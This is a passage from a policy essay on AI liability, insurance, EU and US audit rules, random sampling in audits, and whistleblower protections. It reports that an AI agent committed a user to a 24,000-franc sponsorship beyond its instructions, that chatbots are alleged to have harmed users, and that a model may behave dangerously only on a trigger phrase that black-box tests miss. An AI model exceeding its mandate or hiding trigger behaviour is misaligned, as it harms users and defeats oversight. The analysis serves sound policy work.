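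A recent decision may make nuisance claims harder. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google and other social media companies over children's mental health. A state suing on behalf of the public over a computer break-in is in a different position from a school district, but both must connect a company's design choices to a harm spread across many people.

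### Claims over chatbot harm

People harmed by chatbots often have better evidence than other claimants because the conversation survives. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died, describes what he found in his son's ChatGPT conversations. His lawsuit is one of three negligence cases that Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation, announced in San Francisco on 16 October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another case, in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive.

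A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would otherwise have survived, what the company knew, which tests it ran, or whether a safer design was available. To prove negligence, families will probably need the company's internal records, which they can usually demand only if their claims survive the first motions to dismiss.

Yao nevertheless wants courts to treat interaction logs as the main evidence when an AI agent causes harm. One man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the Davos conference, and it agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log would help a court see where the agent went beyond its instructions and decide whether the user or the developer should pay. Yao would also make reliable logging part of a developer's duty of care. Without that duty, a developer that expects to be sued might prefer to keep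 fewer records.

Foreseeability is another difficulty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Yao discusses one answer, that a developer can foresee general kinds of failure even when it cannot predict a particular one. This may establish a duty, but it doesn't settle how to divide blame between the developer and a user who commits a crime.

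In the case that has gone furthest, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, after her teenage son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so there was no verdict on whether the design was defective or caused the death.

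States have also filed suits. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts that include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. Its evidence of fault includes warnings from experts inside and outside the company that OpenAI allegedly disregarded, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. In September, according to Bot Mutiny, Florida sought an order that would stop the company from building new models unless outsiders supervised the work. The judge had not ruled on it by mid-November. Eight more states sued the company in October over harm to children and dangerous advice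 to adults.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers are addressing AI more explicitly in their policies, mostly by covering less. The data company Verisk has drafted standard exclusions for generative AI, which American insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 2026. These remove cover for injuries, property damage or certain other claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy, which would apply to almost any use or development of AI.

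A smaller market sells cover designed for AI. Since 2025, for example, some insurers at Lloyd's have backed a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays for certain losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Trout and colleagues call such policies early and inconsistent. They cite a survey in which more than 90 percent of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to AI. But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the underlying model. A business that uses a frontier model could therefore buy an AI policy and still have no cover if the model fails.

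Frontier developers have a larger insurance gap. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure but agreed that the cover was far too small for claims of several billion dollars. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

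Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers consider requiring a structured technical investigation before they settle a major claim. The investigation would produce evidence that normally stays hidden when a claim is settled quietly. Others could learn from the findings only if insurers shared them with each other or with a regulator.

### Compensation and prevention

The lawsuits have already produced some compensation, at least for the families who settled with Character.AI. They may produce much more, since injured people have transcripts, identifiable losses and a defendant with the money to pay. People who never learn that an AI system harmed them are the least likely to receive anything, along with the victims of a disaster too large for any developer to pay for.

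It is harder to tell whether liability has made AI safer, though developers have changed their products after lawsuits. In September 2025, shortly after a family alleged that ChatGPT had guided their teenager to suicide, OpenAI announced parental controls. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) quotes Attorney General Bonta as "encouraged" by the company's response. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida asked for outside oversight, and that the company said it would not resume until it had added safeguards.

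Each change followed a legal threat, but also bad publicity and pressure from politicians, and any of these could have caused it. The pause is the most interesting of the three because it affected work inside a laboratory, but OpenAI had also just suffered the July attack and its aftermath. The other two changes dealt with harms that grieving families had already made public, so they are weak evidence that a developer will take precautions against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

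Comparing places with different laws would not help much in finding out whether liability makes developers more careful, because they sell largely the same models everywhere. A company that made its chatbot safer because of California's courts would probably make it safer in Texas too. The most direct evidence may come from the lawsuits, if they bring out internal messages in which managers weighed the risk of being sued against the cost of delaying a release.

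## Outside audits and required procedures for AI companies

Plaintiffs usually can't demand an AI company's internal records until someone gets hurt. Required procedures make the company create such records in advance, and outside audits let someone examine them before a disaster. The European Union relies mainly on required procedures for risky uses of AI, while American states have started to use auditors.

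### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use appears on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have four main procedural duties:

1. Risk management: it must identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test whether the measures work.
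2. Quality management: it must have written procedures for design, testing and data handling, and name the people responsible.
3. Technical documentation: before selling the system, it must describe the design, training data, tests and results, and it must keep this file for ten years.
4. Monitoring after sale: it must collect information on how the system performs in use and report serious incidents.

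The system must also keep automatic logs. These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. There is therefore no enforcement record yet.

The maker of the hiring software can certify it without an outside check by assessing its own compliance, signing a declaration and entering the system in an EU database. The same is true of nearly everything on the list. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose makers may certify their own systems only if they fully apply official European standards. Otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a government, must examine the system. AI in medical devices and similar products goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified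 body.

A company may also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. New York City employers make a similar decision about their hiring tools, but the European rules require the company to write down its reasons and register the system, so a regulator can at least see who has claimed the exemption. Software that profiles people, such as a tool for ranking applicants, cannot qualify.

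### What an inspector could learn from the files

National authorities can demand the documentation and the training data, but they can demand source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

| Record | What an inspector could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | Whether each listed risk has a response, and when staff last updated the file | A risk that staff noticed and left out |
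| Quality procedures | Whether the responsible person approved each release | Whether that person read the test results |
| Technical documentation | Whether a saved copy of the system reproduces the reported results | Worse results that the company did not report |
| Logs | What the system did on a particular day | Events that it does not log, or logs that the company has deleted |
| Monitoring after sale | Whether the company followed up complaints | Harm to people who never knew that software had assessed them |

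The Act requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, although other laws may require longer, so companies may delete them before the ten-year file. A rejected applicant who begins to suspect discrimination a year later may then find that the file still describes the system, but that nobody can reconstruct what it did with the application.

The fines may also encourage concealment. A company can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching the duties for high-risk systems, and up to 7.5 million euros or 1 percent for giving an authority misleading information. Suppose an inspector asks about a breach that would bring the full 15 million euro fine. If the company lies and is caught, it pays both fines, or 22.5 million euros. Lying therefore costs less on average than admitting the breach, unless the chance of being caught is more than two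 in three.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside auditors could look for what a company left out of its files. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They would examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and how managers make safety decisions, because a model can do harm even if the company never sells it.

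The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. At level 2, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

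Even a level 2 audit, the kind proposed for the leading developers, could not rule out serious deception. It would make lying harder, because a company's records, models and employees' statements would all have to agree. But a regulator that treated the audit as proof of compliance would be relying partly on the company's honesty.

The paper proposes letting auditors examine the inner workings of models, the training process, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. Especially sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement. Because a model can change within days, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another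 review.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper would require them to disclose their financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A body modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper calls for urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the audited company, but doesn't recommend one. The Gujarat trial suggests that the question of who pays auditors is too important to postpone.

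The paper also recommends safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith. Testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack may otherwise break the developer's terms of use or the law. The protection would depend on the tester following established good practice. It would not excuse a developer for a violation that the audit revealed.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from more auditing. That is a reason to be careful with their optimism about how quickly the auditing profession could grow, but they are also frank about how little the best current audits can establish.

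### Why testing outputs is not enough

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and other researchers, argues that auditors need more than the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers. No auditor can try every prompt. If a model behaves dangerously only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, thousands of ordinary tests may miss the behavior. An auditor who can see the model's internal calculations can use them to search for inputs that cause failures.

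Black-box testing also can't distinguish the effects of a model from those of the software around it. A chatbot may fail to explain how to make a weapon because the model lacks the information, because it was trained to refuse, or because a filter blocks the answer. If thieves stole the model, it would be harmless only in the first case. An auditor who can briefly retrain a copy of the model can find out whether it contains the information.

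Casper and colleagues distinguish this "white-box" access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Outside-the-box access matters more for finding out whether a company skipped a safety test. An auditor with complete access to a model could measure its abilities, but would need the company's records and staff to learn whether anyone had measured them before release.

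Companies object that wider access could leak valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run white-box tests through a restricted interface or work in a secure room at the company. A harder problem is that wider access doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that building tests that measure what assessors want to measure is still notoriously difficult, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

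### Audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not sell the company related services during the year before or after the audit. The same firm can audit a platform for ten years in a row, compared with three under Gujarat's old rules.

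The platforms published the first full set of audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting and consulting firms did much of the auditing. The auditors recorded failures, so paying for an audit did not guarantee a favorable report. Platforms must publish their responses to the auditors' recommendations, so the reports also give regulators and researchers a list of specific duties to follow up on.

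The audits are less useful for judging whether a platform is safe. The Act requires platforms to reduce broad dangers, such as risks to public health or elections, but does not say how much reduction is enough. Each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor can confirm that a platform met its own target for removing illegal posts within a day, even if that target is too low.

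Nobody knows how accurate the Digital Services Act audits are. In Gujarat, researchers discovered the false readings because engineers returned to the same chimneys, but the Act has no routine for repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests. The European Commission can investigate platforms itself, and its findings against X, Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data show that these investigations are still needed alongside annual audits. But the Commission chooses its cases, so its findings can't be used to estimate how often the audits are wrong.

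### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. From January 2028, each large developer must commission an audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, explain every departure from the law and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general and publish a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces the law's ordinary penalties.

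Auditors will have good access to documents. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The law also requires screening for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But each developer hires its own auditor, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

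Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of all the developer's duties under the Act, while DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe one limited to the duties concerning its safety framework. On the narrower reading, an auditor could check whether the developer had tested a model as promised, but might not have to check whether it had reported every incident.

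Even the narrower audit would fill a gap in SB 53, California's disclosure law, because an auditor could ask for the tests behind a published risk rating. It would help much less with vague promises, such as a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year, but legislators dropped both requirements from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

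### California's auditors

California has begun by regulating the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations. Its original version offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, but a software trade association objected that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

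On 7 December 2026, California legislators proposed the Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). State officials could halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a measure from State Senator Jerry McNerney, possibly the same bill, under which outside evaluators would continuously oversee AI development.

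Auditors who work inside a company could see things that an annual visit would miss, such as whether staff investigate a strange test result when it appears or only tidy up the file before an audit. They might also grow too friendly with the people they watch, as Duflo and colleagues feared the engineers in Gujarat would. Regular rotation would reduce that risk, but each new auditor would need time to learn the company's systems.

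Another bill introduced that day, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make frontier developers report every month on how they use computing power. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill also targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, limits the share of computing power they may devote to AI that improves itself, and requires independent verification of their monthly safety reports. Computing power is a promising target for audits because its use leaves traces in electricity bills and cloud companies' records. Auditors would find it harder to determine what a particular computation was for, and a developer could describe research on self-improvement as ordinary product work.

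### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress is also considering outside evaluations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, and OpenAI backs it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a group of advocacy organisations said that audits must be mandatory and independent.

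In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, but a skipped test alone would not trigger that duty.

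Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. The draft has no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not add standards later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Pollution auditors in Gujarat competed in much the same way, even though they could lose their licences.

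Critics also objected to what would happen after a bad audit. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the one in Illinois. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

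Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino defended a meaningful role for courts because the power to halt a model could be abused, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that the government never does. He said the company would revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

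The promised revision would answer part of Bullock's objection, since a state could then exclude lax evaluators, but laboratories would still hire their own. Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory would probably be the government's only way to see what happens inside it. If that evaluator misses a danger or plays it down, the department will have little evidence to take to court.

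Pooling the money that pays evaluators is one way to remove the conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies at random and repeated some of their tests, it would copy most of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

### Random selection in existing rules

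None of these AI laws and bills uses a lottery to select companies for audit. Illinois will require an audit of every large developer every year. The EU's general rules on product inspections, which also apply to AI systems, require national authorities to prioritize inspections by risk. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, but mainly when a company's answers are insufficient or experts warn of a serious risk.

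The closest European example comes from medical device regulation. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits to manufacturers, including the makers of many AI devices, at random times and at least once every five years. Every manufacturer can expect a visit eventually, so only the date is random.

China uses lotteries much more widely. Under its "double random" system, which the central government introduced in 2015, an agency randomly selects both the businesses to inspect and the inspectors who will visit them, then publishes the results. Selecting inspectors at random makes it harder for a business to cultivate a friendly one. Agencies can also give riskier businesses a higher chance of selection. The system was designed for inspecting businesses in general, and no published study appears to show how it has affected AI developers.

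China's standards for generative AI also use random samples, in this case of training data and model answers. Under a technical document issued in 2024, a provider must have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The provider must also test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

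The provider can carry out these tests itself, which weakens them. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89 percent of a bank of 2,000 questions. It has about a 9 percent chance of passing a test that uses a random 1,000 of them. If the provider draws 20 separate samples and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 84 percent. The authorities could prevent this by drawing the questions themselves. There seems to be no public comparison of providers' reported pass rates with independent tests of the same models, so nobody outside the government can tell how honestly providers report their rates.

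### What to draw at random

Randomly choosing which companies to audit makes little sense for frontier developers, because there are only five. A regulator that audited one a year would leave the other four unexamined, and a dangerous model could be released and retired before its developer was audited. The stakes justify the cost of auditing all five every year. The regulator should instead choose at random which models, records and dates the auditors examine closely.

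Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 records of safety tests a year and has falsified 20 of them. An auditor who checks 100 records at random has about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one false record. If the developer has falsified only one, the chance is 10 percent. Random checks are good at exposing repeated falsification but will usually miss a single false record, even a crucial one. Auditors should therefore always examine the few decisions that matter most, such as the approval of each major release, and check the rest at random.

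An auditor who samples from a list of completed tests will not find tests the developer skipped, because skipped tests leave no record. The auditor should instead start from something that exists whether or not the developer followed the rules, such as the computing jobs that ran on a particular day or the saved versions of a model, and ask for the matching safety records.

Choosing dates at random works in a similar way. If staff used an unapproved model internally for 60 days of the year, an auditor who examined the computing logs for 12 random days would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of those 60. The developer should know in advance that the auditor will examine 12 days but not which ones, and it must not be able to edit the logs afterwards. A cloud company or an outside custodian could hold a copy.

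Random selection of companies makes more sense for the thousands of businesses that use AI to hire staff, grant loans or treat patients. New York City's agency checked only employers that had already published bias audits. If it randomly selected 200 employers from all those with job openings, and 5 percent of that larger group were using covered tools illegally, it could expect to select about ten violators. It could also estimate how common violations are, which it cannot do from complaints. The Gujarat research suggests that the agency should still send most of its inspectors where it expects violations, but a small share of random inspections would show whether it was looking in the right places.

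## Case studies of whistleblowers and the laws that protect them

An outside auditor may spend a few weeks a year at an AI developer, but employees are there when somebody decides to skip a test. Suppose 20 people know about the skipped cyberattack test in the earlier example, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance instead, it is only 18 percent, so the result depends heavily on how willing each employee is to report. At 64 percent, if every report led to a penalty, the fine needed to deter skipping the test would fall from 500 million dollars to about 16 million. The chance of a report may be lower in practice, because employees may wait for a colleague to go first and a company can limit how many of them know.

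### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what leads people to report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what followed.

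| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90 percent |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87 percent |
| Had a grudge | At least 33 percent |
| Had a financial motive | 27 percent |
| Suffered retaliation | 57 to 67 percent |
| Suffered career damage | 43 to 57 percent |
| Reported anonymously | 13 percent |

The figures are ranges where the sources did not settle the point. Many people had more than one motive. Half of the whistleblowers first told somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them.

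Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who spoke up and succeeded. Suppose 100 employees discover a serious breach and 90 of them feel a moral duty to report it. If ten employees report it, including nine who felt that duty, then 90 percent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. But 81 of the 90 who stayed silent had the same motive, so it does not explain who spoke. To find out what keeps people quiet, researchers would need cases that never became public. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what the whistleblowers' colleagues had done, but the information was too sparse to publish.

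The sample is also skewed toward famous cases. Anonymous reports make poorer news stories, so the true share of anonymous whistleblowers is probably higher than 13 percent. The retaliation figure could be too high, because sacked whistleblowers attract reporters, or too low, because employees who expected the worst treatment may never have spoken up. An earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers gives some support to the finding on moral motives. It found that their main reasons were integrity, justice and altruism, although all of them had filed lawsuits that could pay them a share of the proceeds.

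### Rewards for reporting securities fraud

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs a large whistleblower reward programme under a 2010 law. To qualify, a person must offer original information before investigators ask for it, and the information must lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays the person between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected.

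The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that the agency awarded more than 60 million dollars to 48 people that year and refused awards to 275. It reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. Total awards vary widely from year to year. The SEC awarded 255 million dollars to 47 people in 2024 and about 600 million in 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*.

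*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes one of the larger cases, in which insiders revealed that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had used billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million to settle, and three whistleblowers shared $83 million.

The SEC's whistleblower programme has awarded more than 2.2 billion dollars since it began, but estimates of the resulting penalties differ. Beri and Baker cite more than 4 billion between 2010 and 2023, and *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, cites more than 6 billion over a decade. Both figures look low, because awards cannot exceed 30 percent of the money collected. Awards of 2.2 billion therefore imply at least 7.3 billion in penalties, including those in related cases brought by other agencies. None of these totals shows how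 much the government would have recovered without the tips.

The programme's effect on misconduct is less certain. Grunewald writes that this effect is understudied, but that existing research suggests the programme has reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes. The 2010 law also changed many other financial rules, so the effect of rewards is hard to isolate. Experiments give more direct evidence on reporting. A 2023 review that Beri and Baker cite found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, which agrees with the results of the cartel games played in Stockholm and Rome.

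Rewards also attract worthless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, and excluding their tips, the total rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in 2025. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to a penalty, since mistaken penalties weaken deterrence. Careful review prevents such penalties, but critics say the SEC has had only 30 to 50 people to do it.

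### The price of an AI career

California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no rewards. If the state adopted the SEC's percentages, a whistleblower could earn at most $300,000 from the law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If it also copied the SEC's threshold, a whistleblower would earn nothing for reporting a single violation, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

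If an engineer earns 500,000 dollars a year more at a frontier developer than elsewhere, and reporting a breach carries a 50 percent chance of losing that extra pay for four years, the expected loss is 1 million dollars. If whistleblowers receive 30 percent of the penalty, and the report has a one in five chance of producing the maximum penalty of 1 million dollars, the expected reward is 60,000 dollars. The penalty would have to be about 17 million dollars for the expected reward to cover the loss.

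Beri and Baker recommend a larger share for AI whistleblowers unless penalties are high enough to make up the difference. But the share has to stay below 100 percent, or an employee and a company could break the law together, report it and split the surplus. No permissible share of 1 million dollars would therefore be enough for the engineer. A fine on the European scale would provide enough, since the 600 million dollar fine in the earlier example would yield between 60 and 180 million dollars at the SEC's rates.

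### Disputes at AI companies

William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that under the company's former exit agreements, departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI would lose all their equity in it, and those who signed could not tell anyone that they had. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, recounts his testimony. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told the *New York Times* that the equity at stake was worth about 1.7 million dollars. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

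That June, Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to end practices that discourage whistleblowing. A month later the *Washington Post* reported OpenAI employees' complaints that the company had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The dispute resembles the skipped test in the earlier example, but the company's promises about testing were voluntary in 2024, so the employees had no breach of an AI safety law to report.

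In 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead its ethical AI team. Mitchell had protested the departure of a colleague, Timnit Gebru, who left after a dispute over a paper on the risks and environmental costs of large language models. Google said that Mitchell had taken confidential documents. Mitchell later said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again.

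Winshell notes that the AI employees who signed the letter or testified to Congress have continued their careers, while some Meta whistleblowers faced years of unemployment. Like Beri and Baker's sample, these cases are biased because they leave out engineers who took the equity and kept quiet.

### California's protections

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California law protects any employee who tells a government agency or a suitable manager about something they reasonably believe to be illegal, including a breach of SB 53. The new law also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

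The law therefore protects an engineer who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its safety framework, whatever the engineer's job. If the framework never promised the test, the engineer is protected only if they belong to the smaller group and have reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. When a framework is vague, it is hard to accuse the company of breaking it, and employees have fewer violations to report.

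Large developers must give the smaller group an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done, and brief the board every quarter. The law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously. It also does not explicitly protect people who go to the press, as employees worried about unreleased models did in 2026.

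Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and their lawyers' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The state's fine for retaliation is at most 10,000 dollars, so a large developer has more to fear from a lawsuit. Winshell points out that the law does not address taking back equity, which was OpenAI's main means of pressure.

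Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments in early September 2025 limited the new protections to safety staff. Contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to notice a breach. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy criticised the result. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, told Winshell that he could not recall the details of the late changes.

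Winshell's account is persuasive about contractors but understates the protection that remains. It suggests that employees have no protection until harm occurs, unless they are predicting a catastrophe. On the institute's reading, any employee can report a false safety statement or a broken framework commitment before anyone gets hurt. Wiener's claim that SB 53 was new in protecting reports of dangers that are not illegal is also too strong, because American laws on aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports. New York's general whistleblower law also covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety without requiring 50 victims.

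### Europe's channel and two American bills

| Measure | Who could use it | Reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to an AI provider | None | Open since November 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | None | In a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | People with original information on illegal exports | 10 to 30 percent of fines collected | Passed by the Senate in May 2026; awaiting the House in June |

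The EU's AI Act whistleblower tool accepts reports from contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Officials can use its secure inbox to ask an anonymous whistleblower further questions (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), which is useful because a first report about AI may need a good deal of technical explanation. For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but no legal protection from employers. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) said that protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive would begin on 2 August 2026.

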